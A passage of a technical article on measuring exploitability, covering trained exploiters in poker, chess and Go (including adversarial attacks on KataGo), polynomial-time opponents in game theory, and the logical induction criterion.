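Timbers and colleagues reply that delaying LBR's bets is hand-tuning based on poker knowledge, which their method does not use. This is a fair argument for using ISMCTS-BR in games where nobody knows such tricks, but the result also shows that near-perfect scores against simple players do not carry over to a complicated one. This may be because waiting to bet helps an exploiter only if it can already win in the later rounds, which it cannot do early in training.

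### Why the exploiter failed in chess

Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the method has no range to track and reduces to ordinary tree search. In the earlier version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own chess programs, built on AlphaZero's design. The exploiter learned to beat a program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. Three separate runs gave similar results.

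They attribute the failure to a lack of feedback. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so an exploiter that loses every game always receives a result of −1. The network then learns to predict −1 everywhere, which makes all the averages in the search equal, and the exploiter can't identify which of its losing moves came closest to working. Poker provides more feedback, because an exploiter that still loses can be measured by whether it loses fewer chips than before.

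The exploiter failed even though the chess program was weak. With search, the program could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, and without search it could not beat level 0. Using full-strength Stockfish as the exploiter would probably have exposed the weakness at once. The published paper reports chess results only against a player that moves at random, from which the exploiter took about 90% of the possible reward.

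### Go programs with learnable flaws

In Go, the players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. Human players then remove "dead" stones, which could not have escaped capture, and count the score. Most computer versions skip this step and count every stone left on the board.

Timbers and colleagues found that their exploiter learned to use this difference against an AlphaZero-style program. Even without search, that program won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploiter kept playing until the board was nearly full. When both sides then passed, the computer's scoring gave the exploiter the win, although human players would have removed its dead stones and awarded the game to its opponent.

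The program passed because its network misjudged the final position, predicting a certain win (a value of 1.0). The network also assigned passing such a low probability that the search did not examine the move until the very end. By then the search could lower the estimate (to 0.23 in one game), but not enough to change the decision. Timbers and colleagues guess that the program had seen such boards only at the start of its training and had since lost the ability to predict how they end.

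The exploiter's win depended on the scoring, but it counts as exploitation because it was legal under the rules the program was playing, and exploitability is defined by those rules. We can infer little from this flaw about how the program would do against people who remove dead stones.

The published paper compares two more AlphaZero programs, TD25 and MSE, which differ in how they learned to value positions. TD25 won about 77% of the games between them, but the exploiter won about 40% of its games against TD25 and only 20% against MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker player was less exploitable, and that a developer who relied on direct matches would have picked the more vulnerable program.

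These win rates do not support that conclusion. A copy of either program would win half its games against the original if they alternated colors, so an exploiter that wins 20% or 40% has not yet found a weakness in either.

Timbers and colleagues later got much stronger results by training the exploiter in stages, first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. Each stage started with the network learned in the previous one. The exploiter could win some games from the beginning, which avoided the problem that had stopped the chess exploiter. Its final win rate was around 90%.

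The best-known attacks of this kind are on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well in general. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tried three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Go has no bluffing or hidden information, so neither can explain KataGo's flaw.

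### Training cost as a measure of strength

The amount of training an exploiter needs can also indicate how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues demonstrate this in Leduc hold'em with two players of almost equal exploitability. One always folds and loses 1 chip per hand to a best response. The other uses a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ and loses 1.01. The exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy, whose mistakes are less obvious. In Go, the exploiter also needed significantly more training when AlphaZero had more simulations per move.

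An exploiter's training run gives only an upper bound on the computation needed to find a strategy that wins as much. Another method might need far less. In Leduc, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an exploiter, while an exact calculation can beat the same strategy in 30 microseconds, a five-millionth of the time.

Even with one method, the amount of training needed to find a weakness depends heavily on how the training begins. Without the staged training, the exploiter's 20% win rate would have made one of the Go programs look very hard to beat. The chess program would look even harder to beat, since no amount of training in those experiments found its flaws, although ordinary chess engines could probably have beaten it. An exploiter may also find a rare weakness by chance early in one run and miss it in the next.

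The amount of computing needed to train an exploiter can still help compare programs for the same game, if the evaluator uses the same exploiter and settings, repeats each run, and reports how the winnings grow with training. It is a poor guide to a program's safety once somebody has found its flaw. The attack on KataGo took a great deal of computing to discover, but people can now copy it in their own games.

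### How researchers measure exploitability today

Trained exploiters are now familiar, but researchers do not always use them. In *OpenHoldem*, Li and colleagues recommend one as a standard test for no-limit programs. They treat the program under test as part of the environment and train an opponent against it with any suitable learning algorithm. The two then play a match, with AIVAT used to reduce the effect of luck. Unlike ISMCTS-BR, this exploiter can learn from play alone, without access to the program's probabilities.

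*OpenHoldem* reports no results from this test. For its own program, which was trained by reinforcement learning, it gives only an LBR result: LBR lost by more than 335.82 mbb/g over 40,000 hands. It does not say which bets LBR could make or in which rounds. These details matter because Full Cards had beaten two versions of LBR by more than that while losing heavily to a third. A trained exploiter would have been a better test, and the program was fast enough to train one against. It needs only 3.8 milliseconds per decision on one processor core, or about an hour for a million decisions. For the simpler players in the toolkit, *OpenHoldem* rates exploitability in words, from "Very High" to "Low".

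Several papers from 2026 instead report exact figures, but for very small games. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve search programs that can play many different games. They ranked these programs by tournaments in more than 400 games but measured exploitability in only three: Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck.

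One component of the program guesses the opponent's hidden cards from its actions, assuming the opponent plays typically. The exact measurements showed that adding this component raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice, because a worst-case opponent can play untypically on purpose. A tournament could easily miss this problem. In Leduc, a player who always folds loses its ante of one chip every hand. The program was nearly as exploitable as that player even before the component was added, and more exploitable afterward.

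Work on programs that adapt to their opponents relies on small games for a similar reason. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) extended AlphaHoldem, a program for full no-limit hold'em, to learn from earlier hands against the same opponent. They tested the extended program only in Kuhn poker and Leduc, where exploitability can be computed exactly. Knowing the best response also helped them interpret their results. Against unfamiliar opponents in Kuhn poker, the program's average winnings barely rose during training, but they rose steadily as a share of what a best response would win. The program was improving against opponents from whom there was little to gain, so the improvement hardly affected the average.

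In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) chose Leduc, which has 936 information sets, because they could compute exact best responses there. Their program has to infer an opponent's habits from its actions, and comparing its winnings with those of a best response shows how much it loses by having to do so. Against their most reckless opponent, a best response wins 1.26 big blinds per hand, while StratFormer won 0.84 and an equilibrium strategy won 0.02. Against an opponent who calls too often, StratFormer won only 0.02 of a possible 0.53.

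Researchers are slowly extending exact exploitability calculations to larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2025) reports exact exploitability in games such as phantom tic-tac-toe, in which the players cannot see each other's moves. These games are much larger than Leduc but still tiny compared with no-limit hold'em, where researchers continue to report LBR results for new programs.

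Findings from small games, such as the harm from finer card abstractions in Leduc, do not always hold in large ones. Tests in small games can also miss problems. For example, the usual version of Leduc has fixed bet sizes, so a program tested there never has to translate an unfamiliar bet.

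## Opponents limited to polynomial time in game theory

Local best response and a trained exploiter are individual programs, so a strategy that does well against both may still lose to a third. Theorists sometimes make the much broader claim that a strategy loses almost nothing to any opponent that runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the input size). Cryptographers make similar claims about codes, but the idea must be applied to games with some care, because the limit excludes no opponent in a single finite game.

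### Why one game is not enough

Any strategy for a finite game fits in a table with one entry for each information set. A program that looks up its moves in the table takes at most a fixed time per move, and any fixed time counts as polynomial, however long. By this standard, the best response to a no-limit poker program is a polynomial-time strategy, although its table would need something like 10^161 entries. Similarly, for any one 600-digit number, a short program can print the prime factors instantly because it can simply contain them. Factoring becomes difficult only when one program has to handle numbers of every length.

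*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) defines a computational game as an infinite sequence of games, G₁, G₂ and so on, that share the same basic structure but may use longer and longer strings as moves. A strategy is a single program that receives n and plays Gₙ. The program can't store a table of moves for every game in the sequence, because its length is fixed and the games keep growing.

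One could turn no-limit hold'em into such a sequence by keeping the stacks at 200 big blinds and dividing them into ten times as many chips at each step. Researchers study the version with 20,000 chips, which is one member of that sequence, so results about it alone cannot distinguish polynomial-time opponents from other opponents.

### Two measures of size

Polynomial time also has to be measured against some input size. One choice is the size of the full game tree, which *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin in Extensive-Form Games* calls the standard setting, citing early work by Koller and Megiddo (1992). By this measure, a best response takes polynomial time to compute, because one backward pass through the tree finds it, as in limit hold'em. Koller and Megiddo showed that a strategy with the highest possible guaranteed payoff can also be computed in polynomial time if the player has perfect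 recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen or done. For a player who forgets, they proved that deciding whether it can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, so a fast method for this would also solve many problems for which no fast method is known. Poker programs are players of this kind if their card abstraction discards earlier groups.

The other way to measure input size is by the length of the rules, and the game tree can be exponentially larger than that. When the poker competition multiplied its blinds and stacks by 50 in 2010, the number of game states rose from 1.4 × 10^51 to 6.3 × 10^164 by Johanson's count, an increase by a factor of more than 10^113. The number of digits needed to write down the blinds and the stack rose only from five to ten.

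Complexity theorists often represent a game's rules as a circuit of logic gates that computes the payoffs from the players' choices. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) uses such "circuit games" to avoid writing out the whole payoff table. Computing the exact value of a zero-sum circuit game is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2005), in *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, showed that estimating the value to within a fixed margin is easier, but still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

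### A strategy that only an unlimited opponent can beat

Halpern and colleagues describe a small game in which a hider secretly chooses 0 or 1 and seals it in an envelope. A guesser then names 0 or 1, and the hider either opens the envelope or destroys it. The hider wins a point by opening it to show that the guess was wrong, and otherwise loses a point. If the hider chooses at random and always opens the envelope, both players break even on average.

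Two people playing by computer can replace the envelope with a commitment scheme. The hider sends a string of n bits that encodes the choice, and later opens it by sending a key of n − 1 bits. Only one key opens a given string, so the hider cannot change the choice afterwards. If the scheme is secure, no polynomial-time program can do noticeably better than chance at telling a string that hides 0 from one that hides 1.

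An unlimited guesser can try every key. When n is 21, there are about a million keys, and a laptop can try them all almost at once. When n is 129, there are 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and trying them all at a billion billion keys per second would take about 11 trillion years.

In the game as it stands, an unlimited guesser beats every hider every time, so the game value is −1 and every hider strategy has an exploitability of zero. Letting the hider decline to play, for a payoff of zero, raises the game value to zero. A hider who always plays and chooses at random then has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, because the best response wins every game. Yet no polynomial-time guesser wins more than a tiny amount on average, and that amount shrinks rapidly towards zero as n grows.

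This conclusion assumes that secure commitment schemes exist, which nobody has proved, and that the hider uses the scheme properly. Halpern and colleagues point out that a guesser may be able to read the commitment if the hider's random choices are too predictable. A hider who always picks from the same thousand keys, for example, would lose to a guesser who tries all thousand.

### Computational Nash equilibrium

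An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires each player to use a best response, but there may be no best response among polynomial-time strategies. Suppose the guesser tries T keys and guesses at random if none works. If all keys are equally likely, this wins an average of T/2^(n−1) points per game. Trying a few more keys always wins slightly more, so no choice of T is best.

In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, dealt with this by ignoring negligible gains. A function of n is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. The gain from trying keys is negligible when T is polynomial in n, because 2^(n−1) grows faster than any polynomial. A gain of 1/n² is not negligible. Two polynomial-time strategies σ₁ and σ₂ form a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every polynomial-time alternative σ₁′,

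u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + a negligible function of n,

where u₁ is the first player's average payoff, and if the same holds for the second player. Dodis and colleagues kept the underlying game fixed and let only the cryptography grow with n. Halpern and colleagues extended the definition to sequences of games, and proved that any equilibrium of a game with envelopes becomes a computational equilibrium when a suitable cryptographic version replaces it.

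The negligible function may differ for each alternative strategy, so the definition sets no single limit on what opponents can gain. It also restricts gains only once n is large enough. A guesser who won every game up to n = 1,000 and broke even after that would not violate it, but would beat someone using a 128-bit key every time.

Dodis and colleagues used limits on players' computation to replace a trusted mediator, which unlimited players cannot always do. In the game of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or to give way. They get 4 points each if both give way and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. A mediator could choose with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, and tell each player only their own move. Each would average 3⅓ points, and neither would gain by disobeying. Without a mediator,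 two unlimited players cannot both average more than 3 in equilibrium, however long they talk beforehand.

Encryption can replace the mediator. The first player shuffles the three outcomes, encrypts them and sends them to the second player, who picks one without being able to read them. The protocol then reveals to each player only their own move. A polynomial-time second player cannot decrypt the outcomes if the encryption is secure, but an unlimited one could decrypt them and always pick the one in which the first player gives way, winning 5 points every time.

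### The cost of defending against a finite list

There are infinitely many polynomial-time opponents, including the traders in logical induction. But if the list of opponents is finite, one can work out how complicated a good defense has to be. Lipton and Young showed in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994) that a simple defense is enough. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

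Suppose there are n opponents, each with a fixed strategy, and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The defender's best mixed strategy wins at least v on average against every opponent, but it may mix an enormous number of deterministic strategies. Suppose the defender instead draws k deterministic strategies independently from this mixture, then plays one of the k at random in each game.

Against any one opponent, the result is the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at least v. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average can be far too low:

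probability of falling short of v by ε or more ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The expected number of opponents against whom the defender falls short by that much is therefore at most n × e^(−2kε²). This is less than one when

k > ln(n) / (2ε²).

If the expected number is less than one, the number must be zero for at least one draw of k plans. Those k plans come within ε of v against every opponent on the list.

For a million opponents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 69,000 plans. A random draw of about 92,000 plans would work at least 99% of the time. In no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds, a player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds, so payoffs span 400,000 mbb, and an error of 1 mbb/g is 0.0000025 of that range. The table shows how many plans the formula requires.

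| Opponents on the list | Within 1% of the payoff range | Within 50 mbb/g in no-limit | Within 1 mbb/g in no-limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 35,000 | 2.2 × 10^8 | 5.5 × 10^11 |
| One million | 69,000 | 4.4 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Every program of up to one megabyte | 2.8 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^17 |

The number of plans required grows much faster with accuracy than with the number of opponents. Squaring the number of opponents only doubles the number of plans, but cutting the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as many.

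The poker figures are probably much too high, because they allow for plans that win or lose a whole stack on average. Even the best response to a player who always calls wins only 50 big blinds per hand. If no plan on either side averaged more than that, about 7 × 10^10 plans would be enough to defend against a million opponents to within 1 mbb/g.

The figures also understate the resources needed, because a single plan for no-limit poker is a table of astronomical size unless a short program can generate it. The proof draws the plans from the best mixed strategy, so it shows that a small defense exists but gives no practical way to find one. Small defenses are still useful in theory as short proofs about the value of a game, which helps explain why the value is easier to estimate than to compute exactly. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) still uses the result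 in this way.

### Opponents who are not on the list

The guarantee covers only the n opponents and mixtures of them. Suppose the only known exploiters in rock-paper-scissors always play rock or always play scissors. The best defense against these two is to play rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third, which wins an average of 1/3 of a point per game against each. But an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 2/3 of a point per game against this defense. The equilibrium mix breaks even against all three opponents. Choosing the defense that does best against a list of known exploiters may therefore make a player more exploitable than before.

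Lipton and Young give an example in which the list is very long and a slightly stronger opponent still defeats the defense. For any yes-or-no problem that is hard for small circuits, there is a fixed set of about 9s test questions on which every circuit of size s gets at least one-sixth wrong, provided that s is small enough compared with the size of the circuit needed to solve the whole problem. This short test defeats every circuit of size s, even though the number of such circuits is exponential in s. But a circuit larger by a factor roughly equal to the length of a question can store the answers and get every question right.

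Exploiters that adapt to their target are even harder to list. Local best response computes its play from the action probabilities of the program it faces, so changing the program also changes the opponent. A defense against its earlier moves may fail when local best response runs again. Training a new exploiter against the improved program has the same effect, and newly trained attackers beat all three defenses that researchers tried for KataGo.

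## Logical induction's ban on profitable polynomial-time traders

Logical induction describes a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, whereas Lipton and Young's small defenses hold only against a finite list of opponents. The traders bet against the reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements, and a trader exploits the reasoner if it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

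### Probabilities before proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit might reasonably say 10%, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who follows the theory must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

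The usual argument for these rules is that anyone who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a reasoner sells a $1 bet on a claim and a $1 bet on its negation for 40 cents each. Buying both costs 80 cents and pays $1 whether the claim is true or false. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement, because a bookmaker can make one just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner does not. Anyone who has calculated the digit of π can win for certain against someone who gives each possible value a 10% probability. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore protect the reasoner only from betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce.

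### Prices, theorems and traders

On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is also the probability it assigns to φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that day's price. The sequence of daily prices is called the market and must be computable.

A second program, the deductive process, releases theorems. On day n it outputs a finite list Dₙ, which includes everything on the earlier lists. In the main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give theorems high prices long before they appear on the list.

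A trader is a program that, on each day n, produces a trading strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that turns past and current prices into an order to buy and sell shares. For example, a trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the difference. It profits from the inconsistency without having to determine whether φ is true or what φ means.

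Traders may build their formulas from prices and fractions, using addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that never divides by zero. These formulas are continuous, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the order.

### Why orders have to be continuous

Without this restriction, some sentences would have no safe price. Arithmetic can express sentences that refer to themselves, and one of them, χ, means "my price today is below 50 cents". If the reasoner prices χ at 49 cents, χ is true and each buyer gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and each seller gains at least 50 cents. A trader who could buy ten shares below 50 cents and sell ten otherwise would profit at every possible price.

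A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. Suppose it buys ten shares at 49 cents or less and sells ten at 51 cents or more. In between, it orders

1,000 × (0.50 − price) shares,

where a negative number means selling. It buys five shares at 49.5 cents and none at 50 cents, so the reasoner can set the price at 50 cents and lose nothing. The same is true of any continuous order for a single sentence: if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

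Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as limiting how precisely traders can read prices. They prove that if there is a new sentence like χ every day, the reasoner's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The prices get so close to 50 cents that traders cannot tell whether they are above or below it.

### What counts as exploitation

A trader may hold shares in sentences that have not been settled yet, so its cash is a poor measure of its success. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value its holdings in every "world" that is plausible on day n. A world labels every sentence true or false, consistently with "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem in Dₙ, the set released so far, true. The trader's net worth in a world is its cash, plus $1 for each share it owns of a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without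 owning. Its cash is negative if it has spent more than it has received.

A trader exploits the market if the set of values

{net worth on day n in world W : n is any day, W is any world still plausible on day n}

is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, there is some fixed amount that the trader never risks losing more than, and no limit to how much it may turn out to have won.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process doesn't release this theorem until day 11.

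| Day | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10 | −$5.00 | $5.00 |
| 11 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

For ten days, the trader could lose everything it has spent. The theorem then rules out every world in which the trader's shares are worthless, and from that day the trader is certain to gain 50 cents a day. Its net worth never falls below −$5 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market. If the reasoner raised the price to $1 after day 1,000, the trader would keep its $500 but would not have exploited the market, because exploitation requires unlimited gain.

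A trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose a theorem establishes that φ or ψ is true, but neither can be proved alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the theorem is proved, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, and a trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market.

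The definition covers profits that nobody can ever confirm. Suppose the price of a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved falls towards zero. A trader buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but it keeps collecting shares. No theorem ever rules out the worlds in which the sentence is true, so the trader's highest plausible net worth grows without limit, which counts as exploitation even if it never receives any money. The reasoner therefore has to keep the price of such a sentence away from zero and, by a similar argument, away from $1.

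*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition uses worlds. If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, prices would reflect whether each sentence is provable, not whether it is true. When neither a sentence nor its negation is provable, shares in both would be worthless. Valuing each share by whether its sentence is true in a given world makes the two prices add up to $1.

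The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that computes one. The program merges all the traders into a single trader, which they call a trading firm, and then chooses prices at which the firm gains almost nothing.

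The program first needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. No general method can check whether a given program always finishes in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, each listed program may run for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list. The kth trader joins on day k, so the firm handles only finitely many traders each day.

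Some of these traders would lose unlimited amounts, which could cancel out the profits of a successful one. The firm therefore gives each trader a series of copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with a budget of b dollars trades exactly like the original, except that it scales down any trade that could take its net worth below −b dollars in some plausible world. If the original's net worth ever falls to −b dollars or lower in a plausible world, the copy stops trading permanently. An exploiter's losses are limited, so any copy with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades as the exploiter.

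Next, the firm scales down each copy's trades. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the most that all the copies together can lose is

Σ b / 2^(k+b) = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = $2,

where the sum covers every k and every b. If one copy's net worth grows without limit, the firm's does too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains, and the other copies can reduce the total by at most $2.

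The reasoner knows the firm's strategy for the day before it sets the day's prices. To find good prices, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule for adjusting them:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the firm would buy at the old prices,

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. The firm's orders are continuous, so this rule is too. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer then guarantees a fixed point, meaning a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices, one of three things is true of each sentence:

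- The firm doesn't trade it.
- The firm buys it at $1, which is the most a share can be worth.
- The firm sells it at $0, which is the least a share can be worth.

The firm cannot profit from any of these. For example, if the only trader were the one who buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day, the rule would push the price to $1 on the first day, and the trader would gain nothing.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which the program cannot write down. It therefore searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The search always succeeds, because fractions close enough to the fixed point will do. Over all days, the firm's total gain is less than

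1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, the firm's net worth would grow without limit. Its net worth never reaches $1, so no such trader exists.

These figures also limit what each trader can win. If trader k never risks as much as b dollars after joining, 1/2^(k+b) of its net worth from trades after that point, minus the $2 that the other copies might lose, must be less than $1. That net worth therefore stays below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Each trader's limit grows with k and b, so no single limit covers all traders. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, it is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars.

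### What follows from the ban

The criterion restricts only traders' profits, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it by showing that a reasoner lacking any of them would lose unlimited money to some trader. For example, the price of every sentence converges over time.

Suppose the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price is low and sell it each time the price is high, making at least 20 cents per round. It doesn't need to predict when the price will move or know whether φ is true. The proof only requires that such a trader exists, so its program can contain the right thresholds.

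This simple trader breaks the rules by switching abruptly between buying and selling. The version in the proof starts buying gradually when the price falls below 45 cents, and has bought a whole share by the time it has seen a price below 40. It sells in the same way between 55 and 60 cents. It now makes at least 10 cents each round. The trader also never holds more than one share. Without that cap, it might buy 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, and its possible losses would have no limit even if every round ended in a profit.

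With the cap, the trader's net worth never falls below −50 cents, and it rises without limit if the swings continue. The ban rules this out, so the swings must stop. The same argument works for swings of any size around any price, which means the price converges.

For someone who wants good probabilities before a proof arrives, a result about patterns is more useful than convergence alone. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes down one new theorem every day, although the proofs take far longer to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the reasoner's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. If that price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 5 cents and start again, never having more than $1 at risk.

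"Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could believe the next one before verifying it. Where no pattern is available, the reasoner relies on frequencies. If the digits of π are hard enough to predict, the reasoner's price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

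### The cost of the guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. To test one set of candidate prices, the program calculates the value of the firm's order under every possible combination of truth and falsehood for the sentences involved. An order with 100 sentences has about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and the program may have to test very many sets of prices before it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the sequence in which the program lists traders and fractions.

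A cleverer program could be faster, but no logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. If the reasoner's program were that fast, a trader could run it each day to find the day's price for the self-referring sentence χ, then buy one share if the price would be below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. This order is fixed before the trader sees any prices, so it is trivially continuous, and it wins at least 50 cents every time. The trader would risk no more than 50 cents if it waited for the deductive process to settle each sentence before betting on the next. The reasoner can therefore avoid exploitation only if traders lack the time to simulate it.

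The guarantees also don't specify when a price will converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin that the price is still outside after the day computed for it. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. Otherwise, the price settles somewhere below $1, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide provability in every case for a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

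In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say the choice of polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". The construction works just as well with linear-time traders. This makes a faster reasoner possible, but that reasoner may miss patterns that only slower traders can find.

A logical inductor can withstand a larger class of traders if its prices arrive much less often. According to the Alignment Forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an ordinary logical inductor already contains one that withstands exponential-time traders. It consists of the prices from days 2^(2ⁿ), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. By day 2^(2ⁿ), a polynomial-time trader in the original market has had enough time to carry out the calculation that an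 exponential-time trader would use for its nth trade in the slower market. If the exponential-time trader could exploit the slower market, the polynomial-time trader could make the same trades and exploit the original one, which logical induction rules out. However, the fifth set of prices does not arrive until day 4,294,967,296.

### Later work

Another limitation is that someone who cares about a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), has no way to make a logical inductor concentrate on related sentences. A later theory, the boundedly rational inductive agent, applies similar ideas to decisions by giving each one to the trader that bids the most for it, but it does not solve this problem. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the main results of both theories as precise versions of the efficient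 market hypothesis, the idea in economics that nobody can reliably beat the market.

Other researchers have looked for a different basis for mathematical probabilities. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) observes that a logical inductor reasons by induction, because it gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The paper instead studies estimators that base each estimate on arguments about the quantity being estimated. It also proposes a different test, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

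Logical induction remains a standard reference for the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses it in connection with programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Such a program either finds a proof within its time limit or does not. A logical inductor would also give it a probability that the other program will cooperate, which it could update during the search.

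## The poker measures and the logical induction criterion compared

In both poker research and logical induction, a defender is good if some class of opponents cannot win much from it. The two fields differ in which opponents count and how much those opponents may win. In the table, the defender is either the poker strategy under test or the reasoner who sets the prices.

| Measure | Restriction on the exploiter | What the exploiter may see | What counts as a gain | Reach of the result | Does the defender adapt? |
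|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | None | The complete strategy | Average winnings per hand | Calculated for every opponent | No |
| Lifetime threshold | About 61 million hands | The complete strategy | Average winnings, compared with luck over that many hands | Calculated for every opponent, given an assumed standard deviation | No |
| Local best response (LBR) | Looks one action ahead, with a fixed list of bets | The program's action probabilities | Average winnings per hand | Observed for one exploiter | No |
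| Trained exploiter | Training time and learning method | The program's action probabilities, or only its moves | Average winnings per hand, or share of games won | Observed for one exploiter | Not during the test |
| Logical induction criterion | Polynomial running time, continuous orders | All prices up to today's, with limited precision | Unlimited total gain at limited risk | Proved for every trader in the class | Yes, every day |

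In the last column, DeepStack counts as fixed because, although it computes a new strategy at every decision, it always uses the same rule and does not study its opponent. A logical inductor also follows one fixed program, but it counts as adaptive because the program reads each day's orders from the traders before it sets that day's prices.

### Proof and testing

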